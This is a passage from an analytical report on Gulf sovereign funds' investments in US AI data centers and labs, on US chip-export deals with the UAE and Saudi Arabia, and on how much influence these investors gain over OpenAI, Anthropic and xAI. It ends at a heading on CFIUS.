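MGX's minority stake in Vantage Data Centers, reported by The Information, is a clearer case of its money backing Stargate. Vantage is building two of the seven American sites, in Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin, which together account for about a third of the total planned capacity. In April, Epoch AI found both under construction but neither running. Vantage had promised to hand over the first Shackelford building late in 2026, after which the tenant's side still has to get the chips working. That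 took months at Abilene, where two buildings looked finished from the air in March but probably did not begin operating until May.

### The AI Infrastructure Partnership and Aligned

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, founded AIP in September 2024 with MGX, Microsoft and its own infrastructure arm, Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP). The chipmaker Nvidia is also a member, and KIA and the Singaporean state investor Temasek provide additional money. Unlike Stargate, AIP raises a general pool of equity and then looks for data centers and developers to buy or expand.

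AIP's first purchase was Aligned Data Centers. Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced on July 21 that AIP, MGX and GIP had bought all of its equity. The deal valued the company at about $40 billion including debt, so the buyers paid less than that for the shares. MGX was to become the largest shareholder, according to The Information. The law firm Milbank advised Wren House, KIA's infrastructure arm, on the purchase (Milbank, 2026), which suggests that Kuwait invested in Aligned directly as well as through AIP.

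The purchase price went to the sellers, which were funds managed by the Australian firm Macquarie, along with their co-investors, so it did not directly pay for any construction. The sellers may use the money to finance other data centers, but they could equally invest it in other assets, such as toll roads.

The buyers also committed $5 billion in new money to Aligned's expansion. At AIP's planned ratio of debt to equity, this could support nearly $17 billion of construction. The buyers have not published how they will divide the $5 billion among themselves, so the Gulf's share is unknown. Some of MGX's contribution may not be Gulf money, because its fund also has outside investors.

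Aligned puts its capacity at 6.4 gigawatts over 51 campuses, some of them in Brazil, Mexico and Chile. BTW Media points out that this total includes projects the company has yet to deliver, and that each planned campus still needs power, permits and its own funding. Macquarie (2026) compares the 6.4 gigawatts with the 85 megawatts Aligned had in 2018, but the earlier figure covered only working facilities, so the comparison exaggerates how much Aligned has built.

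Aligned is a safer investment than a data center built for a single lab. MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, told Essaid (2025), in *MGX, AIP and BlackRock’s GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres*, that the large cloud companies supply more than 80 percent of Aligned's business. These companies have other income and can pay the rent even if AI disappoints, so Aligned could probably find private owners fairly easily if Gulf funds stayed away. A Gulf investor makes more difference in a project that private investors consider too risky.

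Using a broader measure, MGX expected the companies in its portfolio to have more than 8 gigawatts of capacity under contract by the end of 2026, Aletihad reports. That figure is worldwide, and the contracts can cover data centers that have not been built. It also appears to count each company's full capacity, however small MGX's stake, so it does not measure how much capacity MGX has paid for.

### Power plants and other Gulf ventures

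Developers can wait years to connect a data center to the grid. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will avoid this wait by burning natural gas on site. A separate company may own the power plant and have its own investors and lenders, who rely on the data center to buy the power.

At the Shackelford campus, the data center and its power supply depend on each other. The power company VoltaGrid first had a permit for 709 megawatts of gas engines there, less than half of what the campus needs. In November 2026, Texas replaced it with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). MGX, which owns part of the campus's developer, Vantage, depends on VoltaGrid for the campus to operate at full size. Later projects in Texas may have more trouble, since governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised during the campaign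 to pause data-center permits until the state has new safeguards.

The largest Gulf plan for American power came from ADQ, an Abu Dhabi fund that has since merged into L'imad. In March 2025, ADQ announced an equal partnership with Energy Capital Partners, an American investor in power plants, to supply data centers and other large users. The partners planned to invest $5 billion at first and eventually more than $25 billion in 25 gigawatts of plants, mainly in the United States. The $25 billion and 25 gigawatts were targets set at the launch and don't measure what the partners have built.

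If the venture builds power plants, it could matter more than a similar investment in data centers. Where power is scarce, extra money for buildings and chips mostly raises the price of sites that already have electricity. A new power plant lets developers open data centers that would otherwise have to wait. Al Idrissi told Essaid that AIP's partners were also working on plants that would serve only their own data centers, to avoid raising prices for other consumers.

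Qatar's main American data-center venture is smaller. In September 2025, QIA and the investment firm Blue Owl announced a partnership that would start with more than $3 billion of data-center assets. Those assets can include finished buildings and the debt on them, so QIA may invest much less than $3 billion of new money. Blue Owl also backs the Abilene data center.

The UAE has a reason beyond profit to keep investing in these projects. In a 2025 agreement, it promised to fund American AI capacity at least as large as its own, according to David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser (*OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025). A tax that lowered returns on American data centers would not by itself release the UAE from that promise.

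Gulf investors would still struggle to replace much of the private investment lost to a severe tax. Al Idrissi cited estimates that the world needs to spend more than $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. If a tax reduced spending on that scale by a tenth, the shortfall would be at least $100 billion a year. AIP's whole target, including debt and its private partners' money, would cover one year of that shortfall.

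## Chip exports and the campuses in the Gulf

The UAE promised to fund American data centers as part of a deal for American chips. It needed a deal because the US government controls who may buy them. Until July 2026, Nvidia needed an export license to sell its best AI chips to anyone in the UAE. An export license is the government's permission to ship controlled goods to a named foreign buyer. The rules also cover resale and transfers within the UAE, so a buyer can't legally avoid them by going through a local dealer.

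The permission is valuable because the chips have no good substitute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, chip design is the only major ingredient of AI in which the United States has a monopoly. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* adds that Chinese companies can't make enough chips, or good enough ones, because export controls also limit the machinery they can buy. A Gulf state with land, electricity and cash therefore still needs American consent to build a leading data center. Washington can ask for money, inspection rights or a break with Chinese suppliers in return.

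Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the United States can't easily take them back. But newer chips soon outperform them, and a country that wants to keep up has to go back and buy more.

### From the diffusion rule to the Abu Dhabi deal

The Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule on January 15, 2025, days before leaving office. The rule would have capped chip sales to most countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. The National (2025) also lists Switzerland, India and Israel in this second tier. The rule also restricted exports of some closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

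Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. According to *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The administration never issued one, and in July 2026 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that it no longer planned to, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

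The withdrawal removed the cap, but BIS kept enforcing the license requirement for several groups of countries, including one that the UAE was in because of missile-technology controls. American officials could now approve any number of chips, or none, which gave them more bargaining power than a fixed cap would have.

President Trump was in Abu Dhabi on May 15, the day the diffusion rule would have taken effect. During his visit, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and a planned 5-gigawatt AI data center campus.

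### What the two governments promised

In the published agreement, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the United States promises to help launch a 1-gigawatt data center as part of the campus. The governments also agree to make it easier for UAE funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days. The text is very short and includes no chip quantities, no required amount of investment and no penalty for breaking a promise.

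According to a separate White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE commits to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. The summary connects this commitment to a broader UAE plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador likewise described "dual investments" in the two countries.

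The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserves the campus's computing capacity for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other cloud providers that the governments approve. The UAE also agreed to prevent chips from being diverted and to tighten checks on customers.

The official statements don't mention the chip quantities, as KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* notes, so the figures come only from press reports. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* cited two people who described a draft under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027. G42 would get 20 percent, or 100,000 a year, and American companies would get the rest. Fortune (2025) reported that G42 might buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million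 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, over the life of the deal.

The table includes later decisions as well as the May 2025 promises. "Binding" means that US export law makes the term enforceable.

| Term | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 1 GW data center within a planned 5 GW | Published framework; no penalties |
| Annual chip imports | 500,000, at least through 2027 | Press reports of a draft |
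| G42's share | 20 percent, with the rest for American companies | Press reports of a draft |
| Users of the campus | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Published Commerce Department statement |
| Matching commitment | American data centers at least as large and powerful as the UAE's | Published White House summary; no detailed terms |
| November 2025 approvals | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or equivalent, each for G42 and Humain | Binding; quantities published, security conditions not |
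| July 2026 rule | License-free chips for listed buyers in the UAE | Binding and published |
| MGX's license applications | BIS intends to "favorably review" them | Published statement of intent; no right to a license |

### The first licenses

The first licenses under the agreement went to American companies. In October 2025, BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE after the Emiratis committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States, according to TechInformed. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the approvals covered companies such as Oracle, while G42's applications remained stuck in negotiations. The size of the reciprocal investment is not public, but this is the clearest case of the United States approving chip exports after a promise of Gulf money.

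Microsoft said in early November that it was sending advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE as part of a $15.2 billion investment there, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). On November 19, G42 and Humain each received their own approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That was about a third of G42's annual allowance under the reported draft.

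The approvals require both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the decision declined to give details. G42 says it will run the chips under compliance rules it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

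Saudi Arabia also had outstanding investment promises. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) reported that Humain's approval coincided with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), published during the visit, cited $600 billion in Saudi investment commitments from May. Unlike the UAE's promise, that total is not tied to the size of Saudi data centers.

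In May 2026, a year after the Abu Dhabi announcement, Al Otaiba confirmed that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Hancock reports that the chips were for the new campus. The embassy doesn't say how many arrived.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS changed the system on July 10, 2026, with a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Sellers generally still need a license to ship advanced chips to the UAE, but some buyers there are now exempt. The exemption covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies. It also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list. The rule doesn't limit how many chips an exempt buyer may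 purchase.

G42 and its affiliate Core42 are exempt only until April 6, 2027. After that they must apply again unless they "become U.S. companies". Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define that phrase. The deadline explains the reported talks about selling a majority of G42 to American owners. TNW argues that no company can plan a multi-gigawatt campus around a permission that might lapse within months.

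MGX received a promise that BIS would look favorably on its applications, but no exemption. The rule covers only the UAE, so Humain received nothing from it and still depends on approvals like the one in November 2025. Morgan Lewis, however, expects the UAE's treatment to become the model for other Gulf states.

The rule also makes it easier for American companies to build data centers in the UAE instead of at home. If a US tax fell mainly on domestic data centers, companies on the list could move some of their new computing capacity to the Gulf without waiting for chip licenses.

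*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that it is unclear what the United States got in return. In the rule, BIS values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, but the White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. The larger figure presumably includes money the UAE has only pledged, or its holdings of ordinary stocks and bonds.

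Investment may not have been the main reason for the change. BIS also credits the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. If the rule was largely a reward for military help, it is weaker evidence of how much capital the UAE would offer for chips.

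Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to the clause on MGX for another reason. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. A company linked to Tahnoon had also bought 49 percent of the firm that issues the currency. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, denied that the UAE got its chips because of these deals, and TNW notes that no authority has found improper conduct.

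### How much money the matching commitment requires

Abilene's estimated cost is roughly $26 billion per gigawatt of total capacity. At that price, matching the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi with American construction would cost about $5 billion, and matching the full 5 gigawatts would cost about $130 billion. If lenders supplied three quarters of the $130 billion, the UAE could cover the rest with about $33 billion of equity.

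The cost could be much lower, depending on what counts as UAE investment, which the White House summary doesn't specify. The UAE may "invest in" a data center without paying for all of it. MGX already owns parts of Aligned and Vantage, which together have well over 5 gigawatts running or planned. The UAE would need little new money to match a 5-gigawatt campus if those projects counted in full, but far more if only its share of the cost counted.

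In March 2026, while Iranian missiles and drones were hitting the UAE, Al Otaiba said the country's $1.4 trillion investment plan would stay on track and might speed up (The National, 2026). In July the UAE's trade minister said it was ahead of schedule, TNW reports. But the plan also covers energy, manufacturing and other industries, so neither statement shows how much data-center capacity the UAE has funded.

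The commitment might stop Emirati money from leaving after a tax, but it would not by itself bring in more. Suppose private investors were going to finance 9 gigawatts of American data centers and the UAE 1 gigawatt. If a tax cuts the private total to 7 gigawatts and the UAE still finances the 1 it promised, the total falls from 10 gigawatts to 8. The offset share is zero because the UAE has replaced none of the lost investment.

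But the US government could ask for more. Lawfare argues that the government should use chip access to direct Gulf capital toward American priorities. G42's April 2027 deadline gives the government an opportunity to do so, and if it wanted to soften the effects of a new tax, it might ask the UAE to finance 2 gigawatts instead of 1. How much the UAE agreed to would depend on how badly it wanted the chips and whether it had already secured enough through exempt buyers.

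### Stargate UAE

G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Construction began in 2025. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts Stargate UAE's cost at $30 billion. Hancock gives about the same figure for the entire 5-gigawatt campus, but one gigawatt at Abilene cost nearly that much, so the figure is much more plausible for Stargate UAE alone.

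On October 26, 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts as due to open before the end of the year. The UAE Embassy gives a higher figure for 2026, 500 megawatts, which doesn't match the other accounts. Even if the first 200 megawatts open on time, they will be only 4 percent of the planned campus.

The partners announced a single site of ten square miles, but the other 4 gigawatts may go elsewhere. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them because of the war, and four said it would probably spread the data centers around the country, The Straits Times reports. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details. Both accounts could be true, because the sources expected construction of the first phase to continue.

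### Humain's campuses

Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia and says construction is on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026). In September 2026, Humain was preparing to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors.

That is a small part of what Humain needs. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost more than $150 billion. If $2.5 billion covered a quarter of a project's cost and lenders supplied the rest, it would support $10 billion of construction, or about 0.4 gigawatts. Humain is looking for outside money for its own campuses, so it probably has little to spare for replacing private investors in the United States.

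In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced a data center of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, which Humain would develop and xAI would use. Humain has said in general terms that its program is on schedule, but that doesn't show that any of this data center is running. Humain also owns SpaceX shares, so it could lose money on both the shares and the data center if xAI ran into trouble. MGX faces a similar risk with OpenAI.

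Chip supply is another limit. In May 2025, Nvidia agreed to send Humain 18,000 GB300 chips for its first data centers, but US approval came six months later. That approval was for 35,000 chips, almost twice the first order but far too few for 6 gigawatts.

### Do the campuses add energy and speed?

Supporters argue that the United States is short of electricity and can't build data centers fast enough, while Gulf states have energy, land and money. Hancock reports that Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute calls the Gulf an "external accelerator" for American AI. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, makes a similar case on the UAE Embassy's page and says the Gulf states also want to reinvest in American data centers. The Abu Dhabi campus would run on nuclear, solar and gas power, and its data centers could serve customers across the Middle East, Africa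 and South Asia with less delay than American ones.

So far the Gulf has not been faster at bringing data centers online. By November 2026, Abilene had about 1.2 gigawatts running, while Stargate UAE had not yet opened its first 200 megawatts. The comparison is a little unfair because Abilene started about a year earlier. Licensing negotiations unrelated to energy also delayed the chips for Abu Dhabi. The Gulf may still prove faster now that OpenAI and Oracle can import chips without a license.

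### Do they keep the Gulf off Chinese technology?

The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that broad export controls ceded influence over the Middle East's AI industry to China. On this view, a Gulf state that can't buy Nvidia chips will buy Huawei's, and Chinese companies will then supply its government offices and security services. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sales to G42 and Humain as part of a "Compute Diplomacy" that binds the region to American suppliers.

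G42 has moved closer to the United States. It removed Huawei equipment from its operations, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. The UAE signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on technology supply chains, in January 2026. Al Otaiba has since said that his country is "all in on American tech".

But G42 made its largest break with China before the diffusion rule and the Trump administration's approvals. According to CEPA, a Washington research institute, the Biden administration required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology companies before Microsoft could sell it advanced AI. That suggests strict conditions can win such concessions at least as well as generous sales can. The threat to buy from China is also weaker if, as Lawfare argues, Chinese companies can't supply enough good chips, though it would become stronger if they caught up.

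### Could the chips end up serving China?

Critics worry that someone could smuggle chips from the UAE to China, or that a Chinese company could use them remotely by renting time in an Emirati data center. Customs inspections and chip counts can help detect smuggling but not remote use. To detect remote use, the data center's operator has to know who its customers are and what they are running.

G42's history adds to the concern. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had deepened the company's ties with Huawei and other companies associated with the Chinese military. CEPA also describes the US agency that enforces the export rules as understaffed and poorly equipped.

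G42 is testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture, which uses cryptography to track what its chips do and check who is using them. Helberg told Congress that the system offered "an unprecedented level of transparency". If it works as he described, it addresses remote use better than occasional inspections could. But it is voluntary and still a pilot, and G42 provides the evidence about its own conduct.

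The July rule may have weakened the government's position on this point. The November 2025 approvals came with special security and reporting conditions. The new rule lets G42 buy more chips without a license and adds no comparable conditions to those purchases, although general bans on certain uses and users still apply. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), but his company has a direct interest in the rule. The campus's first chips arrived only in May, so G42's record with them is too short to show whether the safeguards work.

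### Who controls compute in another country?

An American company that operates a data center in Abu Dhabi has to obey Emirati law and depends on the UAE for power, land and security. In a dispute, the UAE government could cut off the power, demand access or seize the equipment. Seized chips would keep working for a while without American cooperation.

The governments tried to limit this risk by reserving the campus for American and approved operators. The reported 80 percent share for American companies would have had a similar effect across all chip imports. But the July rule has no such ratio, and it lets Emirati government agencies buy their own chips. The balance between American and Emirati control now depends on what each buyer orders. A seizure is less likely because the United States could respond by blocking exports of later generations of chips, but doing so would not recover the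 computing power already in the country.

### Wartime strikes

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and another in Bahrain. The Straits Times reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

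The UAE is considering underground data centers, air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. It may put its most sensitive systems inside mountains. Splitting the campus across several sites would limit the damage from one attack, but each site would need its own power connections and protection. Reuters could not determine how much this would add to the cost.

*UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June said large companies would not abandon the Gulf. So far they have been right about the companies' intentions, since OpenAI has kept building. But the headline's claim that the plans were unaffected was wrong, since Reuters reported a redesign three months later.

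The war could also affect how much the UAE invests in the United States. If the danger persuades it to build more of its computing capacity in America, data centers there would gain. But it has formally committed only to matching the capacity it has at home, so if it completed 2 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi instead of 5, it could keep its promise with 3 gigawatts less in the United States.

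## What the owners want and what influence they get

The UAE's matching commitment is a rare public statement of what a Gulf government will give for American technology. Outsiders usually have to infer the owners' aims from what they buy, the economic targets they set and what they ask of Washington. A fund that wants chips or military protection as well as profit might stay if a tax drove private investors away, but it would invest more only if a bigger stake brought more of those benefits.

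### Financial return

Profit is the best-documented aim. According to Varghese, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying over several rounds had helped the firm keep an attractive average price for its Anthropic shares, which is a typical concern for a financial investor. MGX has also invested well beyond the three labs. It joined a $5 billion round for Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data, and two rounds for the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Neither investment has an obvious connection to chip licenses.

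Gulf funds have taken large risks on technology before. PIF and Mubadala invested in the first Vision Fund, a $93 billion fund that the Japanese company SoftBank launched in 2017. One of its best-known investments, the office company WeWork, later went bankrupt. Hancock recalls that analysts criticized the Gulf funds at the time for backing speculative ventures instead of property, infrastructure and listed shares. The funds may have valued a foothold in Silicon Valley more than steady income, which would suggest that they'd accept a lower return on AI after a tax. But they may simply have trusted SoftBank to choose profitable companies, which wouldn't suggest this.

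MGX now has less freedom to accept poor terms for political reasons, because Abu Dhabi has turned to outside investors for the first time (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). Unhappy investors can refuse to join the next fund. Abu Dhabi could more easily accept such terms through Mubadala or L'imad, which invest mainly for the emirate itself.

Profit is also the simplest explanation for Qatar's investments. QIA has bought Anthropic shares in three successive rounds, and the 2026 rule that eased chip exports to the UAE did not cover Qatar.

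### Income after oil and gas

Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12 percent of its GDP by 2030, and that the UAE wants 40 percent by 2031. Targets that high presumably include output that AI helps other industries produce, as well as the sales of AI companies.

Shares in an American lab do little to help meet either target. GDP measures what a country produces within its borders, so a gain on Anthropic shares makes Abu Dhabi richer without adding to the UAE's GDP. To meet the targets, the two governments need domestic data centers, AI companies and businesses that use AI. A US tax that made American labs less profitable would give the governments another reason to invest at home instead.

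Foreign shares are still savings that Gulf states can draw on when oil income falls, and the Iran war made them more important. Semafor reported in spring 2026 that Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, trapping much of the region's oil wealth, and that the World Bank expected the Kuwaiti and Qatari economies to shrink by more than 5 percent. A fund could sell American shares while tankers couldn't leave port. But the war also created more uses for the money at home. Diego López of Global SWF told Semafor that some funds might have to support airlines and finance domestic military companies.

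This pull is strongest in Saudi Arabia. PIF already invests mainly at home, and its strategy for 2026 to 2030 includes a portfolio intended to "drive the growth of the local economy", according to AGSI. Abu Dhabi can give its funds different roles. For example, L'imad plans to invest billions in port infrastructure outside the strait, while ADIA keeps its money abroad.

### Chips, models and local industry

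The UAE and Saudi Arabia both need American chips, and Washington has approved exports alongside promises of investment. But those promises concern American data centers or the American economy in general, and owning part of a lab doesn't seem to help directly with getting chips. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, yet only OpenAI and xAI can import chips into the UAE without a license. If the UAE had an extra $1 billion to spend on access to chips, it would do better to finance an American data center, which counts toward its commitment, than to buy a stake in a lab.

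A stake might also bring early or guaranteed access to a lab's models, though no lab has announced such a benefit for a Gulf shareholder. In France, by contrast, the lab Mistral will get priority in using the computing capacity, up to 3 gigawatts, that MGX plans to develop with it and the state investment bank Bpifrance.

There is better evidence that the owners want to build local industry, especially in Saudi Arabia. Humain invested in xAI only a few months after the two companies announced their Saudi data center. The companies have not said that one deal depended on the other, but each can supply what the other needs. Humain needs a large customer and experience in running big data centers, while xAI needs money and computing capacity.

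If the two deals were connected, Humain might keep its shares even at a poor return. Suppose a tax lowered the return it expected on its $3 billion from 10 percent a year to 8, a loss of $60 million a year. At Abilene's prices, a 500-megawatt data center would cost about $13 billion, and a yearly profit of 1 percent on that is $130 million. Humain would gain more than it lost if it needed the shares to win xAI as a customer. If xAI would have signed the lease anyway, the data center's profit is no reason to accept a poor return on the shares.

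### Security and standing in Washington

The Gulf states depend on the United States for much of their defense. Qatar has long hosted a major American air base at Al Udeid, and the UAE hosts American troops at Al Dhafra. Gulf rulers might hope that investment gives American companies and officials a stronger interest in protecting their countries. Semafor's analysis mentions defense ties as one reason Gulf funds are unlikely to pull money out of the United States quickly, even if their governments are angry with it for starting the war.

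There is less evidence that the funds buy AI shares for protection. American computing power in the Gulf did not stop Iran from attacking Amazon's data centers. A stake in a San Francisco lab gives the US military even less reason to defend Abu Dhabi than an American data center in the city does. In the clearest recent exchange, it was the UAE that helped in the war, and the US government cited that help as a reason to relax chip controls.

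A more plausible motive is to gain favor with the administration. The Emirati and Saudi investment pledges gave President Trump large numbers to announce. But neither pledge is limited to AI, so if a tax made AI less profitable, either government could move money into American energy or manufacturing and still keep its promise. Even if a fund is willing to accept lower returns in America, that may therefore do little for AI unless the administration specifically asks for AI investment.

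Many political benefits also stop growing once an investment reaches a certain size. Suppose Abu Dhabi thinks good relations with a lab are worth $20 million a year, and a $1 billion stake is enough to secure them. That is a strategic premium of two percentage points on the first billion, but a second billion would add nothing to it. After a tax, Abu Dhabi would still have a political reason to keep its stake, but not to add to it. Data centers are different because a promise to match capacity requires more investment in the United States as the UAE builds more at home.

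### Votes and board seats

None of the three labs works like an ordinary company, in which each share carries a vote, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive.

At Anthropic, the seven co-founders control a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. Holders of Class A shares, the class sold to the public, split the other 49.9 percent, however many of the shares exist. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which normally have no votes. If MGX owns about 2 percent of Anthropic, all in Class A shares, it has roughly 1.5 percent of the votes.

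However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the co-founders, chooses most of Anthropic's board. The trust holds a single Class T share, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its board must weigh the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, along with profit. A Gulf fund that complained about the cost of a safety measure therefore could not argue that the board had to put shareholders first.

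Class A holders would gain influence if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg reports that when a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears if the company that holds it is left with fewer than three founders for 90 days. Even then, the trust would elect most of the directors, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

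OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls its board. Bracy (2026), a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation holds a special share, confusingly also called Class N, that would preserve this control even if it sold its entire 26 percent stake. Bracy considers this arrangement a matter for the securities regulator. It also means that even a far larger stake would not let MGX choose the board.

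SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a more familiar structure. Elon Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes before the company listed, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. His Class B shares have ten votes each, and only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Fortune (2026) describes a letter of protest pointing out that Musk could therefore be removed only if he voted for it himself. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of its listing prospectus, also warns investors that he can elect a majority of the board. Humain's stake of a quarter of 1 percent gives it no realistic chance of changing Musk's control.

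None of the labs has announced a board seat for a Gulf fund. Nor is any lab publicly known to have a Gulf observer, who would attend board meetings without voting. By contrast, Microsoft and Silver Lake each have an executive on G42's board.

Investors can sometimes get their way without votes. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later and most of the directors responsible left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, attributes the reversal to a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. MGX did not invest until the following year. It is hard to say how much the investors would have achieved without the employees. The employees could threaten to take their skills to a competitor, which a passive Gulf shareholder can't do.

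### Information, new money and compute

A large investor in a private company often negotiates information rights, which let it see regular accounts and perhaps the company's budget. These rights usually cover finances rather than research, but a budget can reveal how quickly a lab plans to expand. Neither the labs nor the Gulf funds have published such terms. Information rights give a large investor less of an advantage once a company is listed, and Anthropic and SpaceX must now give every shareholder regular financial reports.

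A threat to withhold money from the next funding round is stronger the more a lab needs the money. Anthropic already had ample cash before its listing, so MGX could not have put much pressure on it. OpenAI is more exposed because it is still private and MGX has invested in it at least six times. But SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon have supplied much larger sums.

Gulf investors also have few good alternatives to the American labs. MGX works with Mistral, but Mistral is much smaller. China has capable labs, but a Gulf state that invested heavily in one could lose its access to American chips. Semafor overstates the point a little when it argues that Gulf investors won't redirect tens of billions of dollars to competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI outside the United States because no such competitors exist.

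A tax on AI profits could make a Gulf fund's threat to walk away much stronger, even if its stake remained small. Suppose a lab wants to raise $30 billion and private investors offer $60 billion. If a Gulf fund offering $3 billion walks away, the lab can still raise the full amount. But if a tax reduces the private offers to $27 billion, the lab needs the fund's $3 billion to reach its target. The fund could then ask for a lower share price, a board observer or a data center in its own country.

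Gulf governments could also gain influence over labs that depend on data centers there. OpenAI expects an initial 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, and the full gigawatt would be about a tenth of the capacity Stargate plans for the United States and the UAE combined. A lab that lost a tenth of its capacity would have to delay some work or rent elsewhere at short notice, but it could keep operating. The host government would have more influence if the lab ran a service there that it couldn't easily move. xAI's planned Saudi data center raises the same issue. Anthropic has announced no campus in the Gulf.

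| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI (SpaceX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Nonprofit foundation controls the board | Public shareholders divide 49.9 percent; a trust elects most directors | Musk held 85.1 percent before the listing |
| Gulf board seat | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Information rights | Terms not public | Terms not public; regular reports to all shareholders | Terms not public; regular reports to all shareholders |
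| Withholding new money | Possible; no known threat | Weak, given its cash and stock-market listing | Weak, given its stock-market listing |
| Gulf compute | First 200 MW due in Abu Dhabi | No campus announced | About 500 MW planned in Saudi Arabia |

### How CFIUS limits foreign investors

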